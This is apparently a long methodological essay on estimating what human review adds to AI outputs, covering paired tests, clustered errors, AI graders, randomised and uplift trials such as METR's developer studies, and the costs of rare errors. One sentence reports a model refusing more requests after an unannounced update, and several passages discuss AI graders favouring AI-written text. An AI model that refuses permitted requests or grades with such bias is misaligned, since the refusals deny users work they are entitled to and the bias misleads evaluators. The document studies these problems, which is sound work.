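*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations with 3 to 100 questions that the standard confidence intervals were usually too narrow, and that the bootstrap didn't solve the problem. In an extreme case, if a reviewer fixes nothing and breaks nothing in a pilot of 20 outputs, the estimated standard error is zero, even though 20 outputs are too few to show that review never has any effect. For small paired samples, the paper recommends Bayesian intervals, which start from a wide range of possible accuracies and narrow it as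 data come in.

### Most outputs better, the average worse

Paired tests of numerical errors can contradict one another. Suppose an AI system estimates 100 repair bills, and review reduces the error by 10 euros on 80 of them and increases it by 100 euros on the other 20. Review then improves four out of five estimates but raises the average error by 12 euros.

| Test | Information it uses | z | Verdict |
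|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Direction of each change | 6.0 | Review helped |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Direction, and rank by size | 2.6 | Review helped |
| Paired test of the mean | Direction and size | 2.7 | Review hurt |

All three results are statistically significant. The sign test, which uses the same formula as McNemar's test, counts improvements and declines but doesn't measure their size. The planners' 57.1% success rate didn't measure size either.

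The Wilcoxon test ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and compares the total rank of the improvements with that of the deteriorations. The 80 improvements tie for ranks 1 to 80 and get 40.5 each, for a total of 3,240. The 20 deteriorations hold ranks 81 to 100, for a total of 1,810. The ranks reflect that the deteriorations are larger than the improvements, but not that they are ten times as large. If each deterioration had been 1,000 euros, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test would have given the same results, even though the average error would have been 192 euros larger.

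Researchers often choose the Wilcoxon test because a few extreme values can dominate an average. Davydenko and Fildes report that the 2009 study of supply-chain companies used it on differences in percentage errors for this reason. The test is valid for the mean difference only if the differences are symmetric, and they aren't when reviewers make many small improvements and a few big mistakes. When errors cost money roughly in proportion to their size, the mean is the quantity to test, even if that takes a larger sample.

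### Outputs that share a task or a reviewer

These tests assume that the pairs are independent, which is rarely true. A reviewer who misunderstands a tax rule will introduce an error into every invoice the rule applies to, and a badly designed form can cause the same mistake across a whole batch. A hundred pairs linked in this way contain less information than a hundred independent ones.

Miller measured how much the standard error of a language model's test score changes after accounting for questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error became 3.05 times as large. On two other tests, it became 1.88 and 1.10 times as large.

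A harder group distorts a paired comparison less, because its difficulty affects both versions. The problem is that the effect of review differs between groups. Suppose ten people each checked 100 of the 1,000 outputs. Five of them each fixed 13 outputs and broke 1, and the other five each fixed 3 and broke 7. The totals are still 80 fixed and 40 broken, so McNemar's test still gives 3.65.

But five of the ten reviewers each have an average gain of 12 points, and the other five each have an average of −4. Treating these ten averages as the data gives a standard error of 2.7 points instead of 1.1, and a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10 points. We can no longer be confident that review by other people like these would help. Giving the same ten reviewers more outputs would narrow the interval much less than recruiting more reviewers would.

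The bootstrap can handle this too if it resamples whole reviewers. Each round draws ten reviewers from the original ten, with repeats allowed, keeps all the outputs of each reviewer drawn, and recalculates the gain. If effects may differ between tasks, the analyst resamples whole tasks instead, which also works for AvgRelMAE. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases. With only ten reviewers, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which is a little too low.

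When tasks and reviewers both matter, their effects can be estimated together with a mixed model, a regression that treats the study's tasks, reviewers and items as samples from larger populations. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fitted one to the scores of six language models on 1,497 shared questions. His first version included a term for the subject but not for the individual question, and gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. Adding the question term reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a simple paired test. Leaving out the question term therefore loses most of the benefit of pairing.

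A model of human review also needs to let the effect of review vary between reviewers. A term that only accounts for some reviewers getting harder items adds the same amount to the scores before and after review, so it cancels out of the difference and leaves the standard error too small. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, needs a table of individual items, so an organisation that stores only its average scores can't use it.

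Whether differences between reviewers count as uncertainty depends on which reviewers the result is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for the fixed set but not for all similar questions. Similarly, if the ten reviewers will do all of the firm's future checking in equal shares, the standard error of 1.1 points is about right. If the firm plans to hire others, it should use 2.7 points.

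The firm may also want to know which reviewers are best, but comparing every pair produces false alarms. Mandujano Reyes simulated the results of four equally good models on the same test. Comparing all six pairs without a correction gave at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons reduced this to 4%.

### Errors that graders share

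Grading thousands of outputs twice is expensive, so an organisation may want to use an AI grader. Comparing paired scores cancels out some of the grader's errors. If the grader is too strict, both scores fall by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes. But if it is biased towards the AI system's style over the reviewer's, it will favour the AI-alone version every time.

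Grading more outputs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders judge whether 141 AI responses were safe. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In his safety and political-ideology applications, standard errors that ignored choices like which grader to use were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using several graders reduces this uncertainty, provided each one scores the output both before and after review.

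The grader also needs a fresh conversation for each version. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI grader that assessed several comments on a scientific paper in one conversation. Its early judgements influenced later ones. It rated three similar comments "significant" with nearly identical reasoning, while experts consistently rated them only "marginally significant". A grader that sees the AI-alone version and then the reviewed one could carry over its opinion in the same way, which would hide part of the reviewer's effect.

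Averaging over graders can't remove a mistake that all of them make. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, compared human and AI reviews of 72 student data analyses. Their four AI reviewers had different instructions but ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four missed the same 271 problems that people had raised, often in the interpretation of results or the coherence of the argument. People also missed many technical errors that the AI reviewers found.

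If the grader misses the same kinds of errors as the AI system, it will score the output no higher after a reviewer corrects them, and may even score it lower. Review will then appear least useful for the errors that only a person would catch.

Graders can agree with each other and still miss a correction. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when several people have seen the same AI suggestion, because the suggestion may lead them all to the same mistake. A safer check is to have experts write down the right answer for a random sample of items before they see either version. Comparing the ordinary grades with these answers shows how often the graders miss a correction.

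### Anchoring and missing outcomes

Reviewers also tend to stay too close to the AI output in front of them, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring doesn't bias the estimate of what review adds in practice, because reviewers in ordinary use see the output too. But it means the reviewed version isn't evidence of what the person would have produced alone. If review adds nothing, the reviewer may have lacked the knowledge to improve the output, or may have had the knowledge but been misled by a plausible answer. The before-and-after pairs look the same in both cases, although training would help with the first and having reviewers answer before they see the AI's version might help with the second. Telling the two cases apart requires another condition in which people work without the AI output, ideally with random assignment.

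Beck and colleagues cite research in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide. A pilot with no time limit may therefore overestimate what reviewers will add during a busy week.

Organisations that already have reviewers can sometimes analyse their logs instead of running a pilot. This works for sales forecasts, because actual sales can be compared with the forecast both before and after review. But most logs contain an outcome only for the version that someone used. If a doctor discards an AI draft, nobody knows how the patient would have responded to it.

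Output can differ greatly before and after review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Studies often measured how much of the text clinicians changed, but that doesn't measure how much the message improved. A doctor can rewrite a whole message without improving it, and correcting one digit in a dose can prevent an overdose.

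Leaving out the discarded drafts would also distort the result, since clinicians presumably discard the ones they consider worst. Suppose they keep 20 of 100 drafts and improve them by an average of 0.2 points, and replace the other 80 with replies that are 1 point better. Review then adds an average of 0.2 points to the kept drafts, but 0.84 points across all 100. If the organisation has saved the discarded drafts, blind graders can still score them, though their scores are a substitute for the missing outcomes.

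## Randomised trials and uplift studies

An organisation can estimate what human review adds by randomly assigning each AI output to be reviewed or released unreviewed, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups. Each output's outcome is observed only with review or only without it, but with enough outputs the groups will be about equally difficult on average.

Most existing trials of people and AI are uplift studies, which randomise who gets to use AI.

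### What an uplift study randomises

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, most often on biological risks. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms (groups that get different treatment), and the median study had 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer, because AI doesn't always improve people's performance in these studies.

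Neither arm of an uplift study has AI output standing by itself, so a trial of review needs different arms:

| | First arm | Second arm | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | Person alone | Person with AI | The value of giving people AI |
| Trial of review | AI-alone output | Reviewed output | The value of adding review |

In the arm without review, the AI output must be released or graded exactly as the system produced it. If a colleague fixes the formatting or removes obvious nonsense first, that colleague is a reviewer, and the trial compares two kinds of review. An automatic filter can stay if the organisation would keep it after dropping review. The practitioners had the same trouble defining "without AI". One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so the effect is always relative to some earlier tool.

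### Outputs, reviewers or teams

A trial of human review can randomise single outputs, reviewers or whole teams. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises basing this choice on how participants can affect one another.

If each output is randomly assigned to be reviewed or not, every reviewer's queue contributes to both arms, so differences between reviewers largely cancel out. But review can also affect the outputs that skip it. A reviewer who notices that the AI system misreads a certain form may get someone to fix its instructions, which improves the unreviewed outputs too and makes review look less useful than it is. A lighter workload creates the opposite bias, because a reviewer who sees only half the queue has twice as long for each output and may catch errors they would miss with a full queue.

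Randomising reviewers keeps the workload realistic, because each person's queue is either all reviewed or all released without review. Colleagues in different arms still talk to one another, though. Randomising teams keeps most of that talk within one arm, but a trial usually has few teams, and they may differ for reasons unrelated to review.

Precision also suffers as the units get larger. Suppose 8 teams of 5 reviewers handle 25 outputs each, 1,000 in all. The scores have a variance of 100, of which 95 comes from differences between outputs, 3 from differences between reviewers in the same team, and 2 from differences between teams. Half of the units go to each arm, and review has the same effect for everyone:

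| The coin decides for each | Variance of the difference between arms | Standard error | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 × (95/500) | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| Reviewer, within teams | 2 × (95/500 + 3/20) | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| Team | 2 × (95/500 + 3/20 + 2/4) | 1.30 | 3.6 |

The trial that randomises teams would need more than four times as many teams to match the precision of randomising outputs, even though differences between teams make up only 2% of the variance. The 3.6 figure is also optimistic, because the usual formula understates the uncertainty when there are only eight teams.

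These figures use the usual 5% significance level. The guidelines set the level at 0.5% for new causal claims, which requires about 70% more outputs for the same chance of detecting an effect. The stricter level seems right for a result that regulators will rely on. A firm deciding whether to keep its own reviewers can reasonably accept a higher risk of a false positive.

### Keeping the arms apart

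Control group participants in an uplift study can open a chatbot on their phone, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Practitioners have suggested monitoring participants, blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to having used AI.

In a trial of review, someone may check an output that was assigned to go out unreviewed. Suppose this happens to 10% of the outputs in the arm without review, while 5% of those in the review arm are never reviewed. Assignment then changes whether an output is reviewed in only 85% of cases, so a true gain of 4 points appears as 3.4 if those outputs are typical. Moving the checked outputs into the review arm afterwards would be worse, because people presumably check the ones that look wrong. The analyst should compare the outputs as they were randomly assigned, and can divide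 the difference by 0.85 to estimate the effect of actually reviewing an output.

The AI system may also change during the trial. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted four launches of new frontier models during its own biology trial. If an update reaches both arms on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result describes review of a changing system. The guidelines therefore recommend fixing the model version.

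Participants in an uplift study know whether they can use AI, and their expectations can affect how they work. A trial of review has an advantage here, since customers and graders needn't know which outputs a person has checked. But the reviewers know they are being measured, and may check more carefully than usual.

One practitioner considered phased launches an underused opportunity for randomised trials, because companies rarely give a new tool to everybody at once. A firm that plans to stop reviewing AI outputs could also randomise the order in which its offices stop, then compare the offices that have stopped with those still reviewing.

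### METR's first developer trial

METR has also run two trials with software developers, and a trial of review could run into many of the same problems.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

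The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Today's coding agents are far more capable, so the 19% is mainly of historical interest. But the developers' misjudgement of AI's effect is still a good reason not to evaluate review by asking reviewers how much they contribute.

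Listing the tasks before the coin toss was an important part of the design. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, but AI can raise both without improving productivity if it writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pieces. A trial of human review that counts corrections has the same weakness.

Compliance was good. The researchers watched recordings of 54 tasks on which AI was forbidden and saw 3 cases of cheating.

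### Log times and total hours

Becker and colleagues wanted the ratio of the average time with AI to the average time without it. They estimated it with a regression on logarithms:

log(time) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI is allowed, otherwise 0) + *d* × log(forecast time without AI)

Taking logs suits the question because the effect of AI is then modelled as a multiplier, exp(*b*), that is the same whether a task takes ten minutes or three hours. Here *b* was about 0.174, which gives a multiplier of 1.19, so tasks took about 19% longer with AI.

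The forecasts make it possible to adjust for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were somewhat harder, and developers forecast that they would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. The raw ratio of average times shows a 34% slowdown, but dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to account for this difference reduces it to about 22%, close to the regression estimate. The adjustment is fair because the developers made their forecasts before the random assignment. It also makes the estimate more precise, since forecasts and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, enough to remove roughly a third of the variance. A trial of review would therefore benefit from recording an estimate of each output's difficulty before assigning it.

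The slowdown appeared however the researchers calculated it:

| Calculation | Extra time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Main regression | 19% |
| Ratio of average times, without adjustment | 34% |
| Excluding 25 tasks that had a different randomisation method | 20% |
| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | 21% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing data on revision time | 14% or 23% |

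Three other regressions gave similar results. Accounting for each developer having done several tasks left the confidence interval about the same or somewhat wider.

The exponentiated coefficient equals the ratio of average times only if the variation that the model doesn't explain is the same with and without AI. If AI speeds up short tasks and slows down long ones, the answers diverge. Suppose nine tasks take 1 hour each without AI and half an hour with it, while a tenth takes 10 hours without AI and 16 hours with it:

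| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten percentage changes | 39% less time |
| Average change in log time, converted back | 44% less time |
| Change in total hours (19 → 20.5) | 8% more time |

Becker and colleagues point out that their method differs from averaging the percentage changes of individual tasks. An organisation that pays by the hour needs to know the change in total time. The ratio of average times estimates this directly, but a few long tasks can make the estimate very noisy.

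### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results alongside the earlier one:

| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
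| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR called the data "very weak evidence" of how much the speedup had grown, mainly because the trial missed the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. More developers than before turned down a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

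Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%, but if the developer withholds those four from the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

Unlike holding tasks back before randomisation, dropping them afterwards makes the comparison of the remaining tasks unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it had been assigned to be done without AI, and one of them completed no such tasks. The time measurements had also become less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and it was unclear which task those minutes belonged to. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions.

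METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup, and the first trial offers some support for this. In that trial, AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had predicted a large time saving, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. Developers were too optimistic overall but could tell which tasks suited AI, so the tasks they later withheld were probably ones where it would have helped.

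In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for such differences in the later data. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for a single developer was 25%. These figures are rough. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger gap, and didn't calculate the uncertainty.

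TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed, which raised the overall estimate to 20%. The missing tasks may have been even more extreme. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, a 90% time saving.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers don't choose, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would remove any reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

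A trial of review would leave out any outputs that managers refuse to release unchecked. If the managers are right about which outputs are risky, these are the cases where review does the most good, so the trial would underestimate the value of review.

### Estimates without random assignment

METR has meanwhile tried cheaper methods. One study (METR, 2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the actual time, and METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

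METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees, who knew that beliefs had differed from measurements in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) describes an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, at one hour each. AI halves the time for a code change, and the engineer now makes eight of them along with the four documents. The old day's work would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, a productivity gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions,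 the gain in value lies between the two.

Review can also change the mix of work, because a firm may give its AI system harder jobs if it knows a person will check everything. A trial on today's outputs then measures the value of review for work that the firm would stop giving the system if it dropped review.

A later estimate was based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. METR has since published its own assessment of how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic in October 2026.

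### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

When a judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done without it, so the judge's error rate is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that a randomised trial can still measure the difference between two error rates.

Here is an invented trial in which the coin decides whether the judge sees an algorithm's advice:

| | Without advice | With advice |
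|---|---|---|
| Released, committed a crime (wrong decision) | 90 | 95 |
| Released, committed no crime (right decision) | 510 | 555 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 400 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Let *N* be the number of defendants in each arm who would commit no crime if released. It is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both arms. The judge wrongly demanded bail from *N* − 510 of them without advice, and from *N* − 555 with it. Adding the wrong releases gives the total number of errors:

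- without advice: 90 + *N* − 510 = *N* − 420
- with advice: 95 + *N* − 555 = *N* − 460

Advice therefore prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases, whatever *N* is. The method also works if one kind of error is worse than the other. If a wrong release counts three times as much as a wrong demand for bail, the improvement is 45 − 3 × 5 = 30. The method requires that defendants' behaviour depends only on the decision, so they mustn't know whether the judge saw the advice.

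The same arithmetic applies to review if the first column contains the AI system's own decisions, carried out without human review. The framework allows for an AI-only arm, but running one is often illegal. Without that arm, the trial may only provide bounds on how well the AI would have done alone.

The Dane County bail data show where those limits come from. In the arm without advice, the judge and the algorithm disagreed in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm would have recommended cash bail, so the outcome of release is known. In the other 89, the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would have recommended release, so that outcome is unknown. The algorithm might have been right about all 89 or none of them, which leaves the difference in error rates uncertain by up to 9.4 percentage points in either direction. Because the arms are comparable,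 the arm with advice helps narrow this range. In that arm, the judge demanded bail against a recommendation of release in only 70 of 948 cases.

A company that reviews AI decisions on loans or job applications can do a similar count before planning a trial. If the reviewer rarely rejects anyone the AI system would accept, the company's existing records may be enough for a useful answer.

### Describing behaviour instead of testing for an effect

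Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had internet access only, and five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model:

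| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test then confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The apparently large effect in the first row could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap of two or more people in either direction would still occur about half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have made the groups more alike.

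Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record where people get stuck and what mistakes they make. In an earlier version of the set-up, for instance, ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A pass rate would not have revealed this mistake, and knowing about it suggests a specific fix.

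They still favour large studies where possible, as long as the aim is to see more kinds of behaviour. As a rule of thumb, if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they recommend at least 100 people in the group with AI, so that the study can pick up successes that occur about 1% of the time. However, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63% with 100 people, and reaching 95% takes about 300.

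Romero-Severson and colleagues' argument is strongest before a trial. Watching ten reviewers at work might show that they never open the source documents, in which case measuring their effect precisely would waste money. The argument is weaker when someone has to decide whether to keep paying for review, because that is a "go/no-go" decision, the kind they say uplift studies don't currently feed into. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, and don't make the average effect meaningless.

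### A workable trial of review

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides small claims, and 10% of customers complain about its decisions. The insurer wants to know whether review would reduce this to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, it needs about 1,350 claims in each arm:

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,350

If graders could judge the decisions as right or wrong instead, and review fixed 4% and broke 1%, about 430 before-and-after pairs would be enough to detect the same 3-point gain. The insurer should therefore start with the pairs, and run the trial only if it cares about something that graders can't judge, such as how customers react. The trial could go as follows:

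1. Write down which result would lead the insurer to keep review and which would lead it to stop. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, similarly ask developers to state which findings would overturn their conclusions.
2. List all the claims and save the AI system's decision on each before the coin toss. If managers won't release some of them unchecked, take those out now, report how many there are, and have blind graders score both versions.
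3. Toss the coin claim by claim, separately for each reviewer and type of claim. Give reviewers enough other work to keep their pace normal.
4. Send the decisions in the arm without review straight to customers, with the same wording and the same delay as the others.
5. Fix the model version, and don't use what reviewers learn to improve the system until the trial is over.
6. Count complaints for every claim in the arm to which the coin assigned it, and record the time reviewers spend, which the insurer will need when it works out the costs.

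A variation needs far fewer claims. The reviewer checks every claim, and a coin toss then determines whether the customer gets the AI's version or the reviewed one. The toss matters only for claims the reviewer changed, because the others have only one version. Suppose the reviewer changes 20% of decisions, and 25% of the affected customers would complain about the AI's version but 10% about the reviewed one. Review again lowers the overall complaint rate by 3 percentage points, but detecting this takes only about 190 changed decisions, or 970 claims in total instead of 2,700.

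However, the insurer would knowingly send out decisions its own reviewer considers wrong. That may be acceptable for the wording of a letter, or for a small payment that the insurer can correct later, but not for a drug dose. Reviewers might also put less effort into corrections that they know may be discarded at random.

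## Costs, stakes and rare errors

To decide whether review is worth paying for, an organisation has to put a price on errors and on the reviewer's time. Take the reviewer who checked 1,000 outputs, fixed 80 and broke 40, and suppose each error costs $50 and each check costs $3:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | 80 × $50 | $4,000 |
| Loss introduced | 40 × $50 | −$2,000 |
| Cost of review | 1,000 × $3 | −$3,000 |
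| Marginal value of review | | −$1,000 |

Accuracy rises by 4 points, in line with the catch-and-harm identity, but the organisation loses $1,000. Review removes a net 40 errors for $3,000, so it would break even if each error cost $75. Lijo recommends reporting a break-even price like this and letting readers compare it with their own stakes. In his example, an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Many managers couldn't say exactly what an error costs them, but they would know whether it is far above or below $75.

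If one of the 80 fixed errors would have cost $20,000, the loss avoided becomes 79 × $50 + $20,000 = $23,950, and review has a net value of $18,950. If the $20,000 error is instead one of the 40 the reviewer introduced, review has a net loss of $20,950. The accuracy gain is 4 points in all three cases.

A result that depends on one event is a poor forecast for the next 1,000 outputs. Preventing a $20,000 error instead of a $50 one adds $19,950, so this review process breaks even if that happens about once in 20,000 outputs. If it happens once in 10,000, the process earns an average of about $1,000 per 1,000 outputs. But roughly nine out of ten pilots with 1,000 outputs would include no such event and would typically show a loss of about $1,000.

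### The referee's objection

When Nature Human Behaviour reviewed the manuscript that became the 2024 meta-analysis, a referee raised the problem that measures of average performance miss the benefit of human involvement in unusual cases. The referee expected either the person or the AI to perform better on average on most tasks, so combining them would rarely improve the average. In the referee's view, people stay involved in radiology and bail decisions because of worries about unusual cases, and an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system.

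Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and proposed composite measures that include the expected cost of each kind of error. Such measures could favour keeping people involved even where the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. They also recommended comparing the human-AI combination with the person alone where full automation is impossible for legal or ethical reasons.

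The first answer meets the objection, and the $20,000 example is a simple version of it. The second doesn't, because it uses the person alone as the baseline instead of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also attached the condition that people really do prevent the rare, severe errors, which the referee took for granted. That isn't obvious, given the prevalence effect.

### Measuring errors that almost never happen

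A clean record is weak evidence that severe errors are rare. If 300 outputs contain no severe errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a batch of 300 would be clean about 5% of the time. In general, *n* clean outputs are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*. In Lijo's main example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.85%, and showing that the rate is that low takes 352 audited drafts with no errors.

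Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus to screen 3,035 records for *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review of research on the heat that human activity releases in cities. They checked 90 of the records that the model had rejected with high confidence and found no mistakes, a result still consistent with a miss rate of about 4%. They also checked 60 medium-confidence rejections, of which nine looked doubtful but none proved relevant. They checked the rest of that group anyway and found 12 relevant papers.

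Measuring what share of severe errors a reviewer catches is harder still. If severe errors occur once in 10,000 outputs, collecting 30 of them takes about 300,000 outputs, and a catch rate based on 30 errors can have a standard error of 9 percentage points.

Planting errors avoids having to wait for rare ones to occur. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested whether AI systems could tell if account balances matched a list of transactions, with a discrepancy planted in half of the cases. A script chose the figures before writing the documents, so the right answers were known. Even so, one answer key in another task was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared to make no mistakes because its error matched the one in the key.

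Planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and they can change how people work. When Lijo told an AI reviewer the true error rate of the drafts, the reviewer switched abruptly from hardly checking to checking everything as the rate rose. The switch came near the rate at which checking became worthwhile. If people react similarly, planting enough errors to measure the catch rate could prompt checks that reviewers would otherwise skip. Planting fewer errors over a longer period reduces this risk.

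Another option is to oversample the high-stakes cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are high-stakes, and graders check all of these and a random 200 of the other 9,900. Each of those 200 stands for 49.5 outputs. If the graders find 5 errors in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimated total is 5 + 2 × 49.5 = 104, or about 1% of outputs. Without the weights, the estimate would be 7 errors in 300, or 2.3%. The weights also make the estimate less stable, since one more error in the second group would add about 50 to the total.

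*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used this approach to estimate how much of $126.4 billion in grants to US universities was for research. AI models read 121,070 short descriptions, many of which appeared on several grants. One description, "Education", covered $13.9 billion, so misreading it would affect the estimate more than misreading thousands of others. Koomullil set each description's chance of human review in proportion to its dollars multiplied by the predicted error in the AI's label. In a replay with 100 human labels, the typical error in the estimated total was 42% smaller than when the chance depended on dollars alone.

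The method depends on good error predictions, and it did worse than sampling by dollar value when those predictions were poorly calibrated. Its confidence intervals were also too narrow when some descriptions had almost no chance of selection. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every description helped with both problems. An organisation that oversamples the cases it considers risky needs the same safeguard, because some severe errors will be in outputs it considered safe.

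### The value of the next review

So far, the marginal value of review has meant the value of reviewing all outputs compared with reviewing none. Economists usually use "marginal" for one more unit, which here is the next review. For a single output, its expected value is:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the reviewer fixes it × cost of the error
− chance that the AI is right × chance that the reviewer breaks it × cost of the new error
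− cost of the review

All of these can differ between outputs. Suppose the AI system in the $50 example had marked 200 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and most of the fixes were among them:

| | Fixed | Broken | Cost of review | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 uncertain outputs | 60 | 10 | $600 | +$1,900 |
| 800 other outputs | 20 | 30 | $2,400 | −$2,900 |
| All outputs | 80 | 40 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |

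Reviewing only the uncertain outputs turns a loss of $1,000 into a gain of $1,900. Ideally, the organisation would rank the outputs by the value of reviewing them and stop when the next review is no longer worth its cost.

If an organisation can review only a fixed number of outputs, only their ranking matters. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that any score that ranks the outputs in the same order leads to the same selection, even if its probabilities are wrong. But the organisation needs probabilities it can trust to decide how many reviews to pay for.

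### Choosing which outputs people check

The simplest rule is to check the outputs in which the AI system is least confident. Ahuja tested this rule on six kinds of financial paperwork with four AI models, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. The confidence cut-off was chosen on half of the cases and applied to the other half. A person had to check every output when the tools stated no confidence, but only 49% when the tools had to cite their sources and state their confidence. With those requirements, 17 of 20 set-ups stayed within the error limit. But stated confidence was almost useless for summaries of real company filings, where it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

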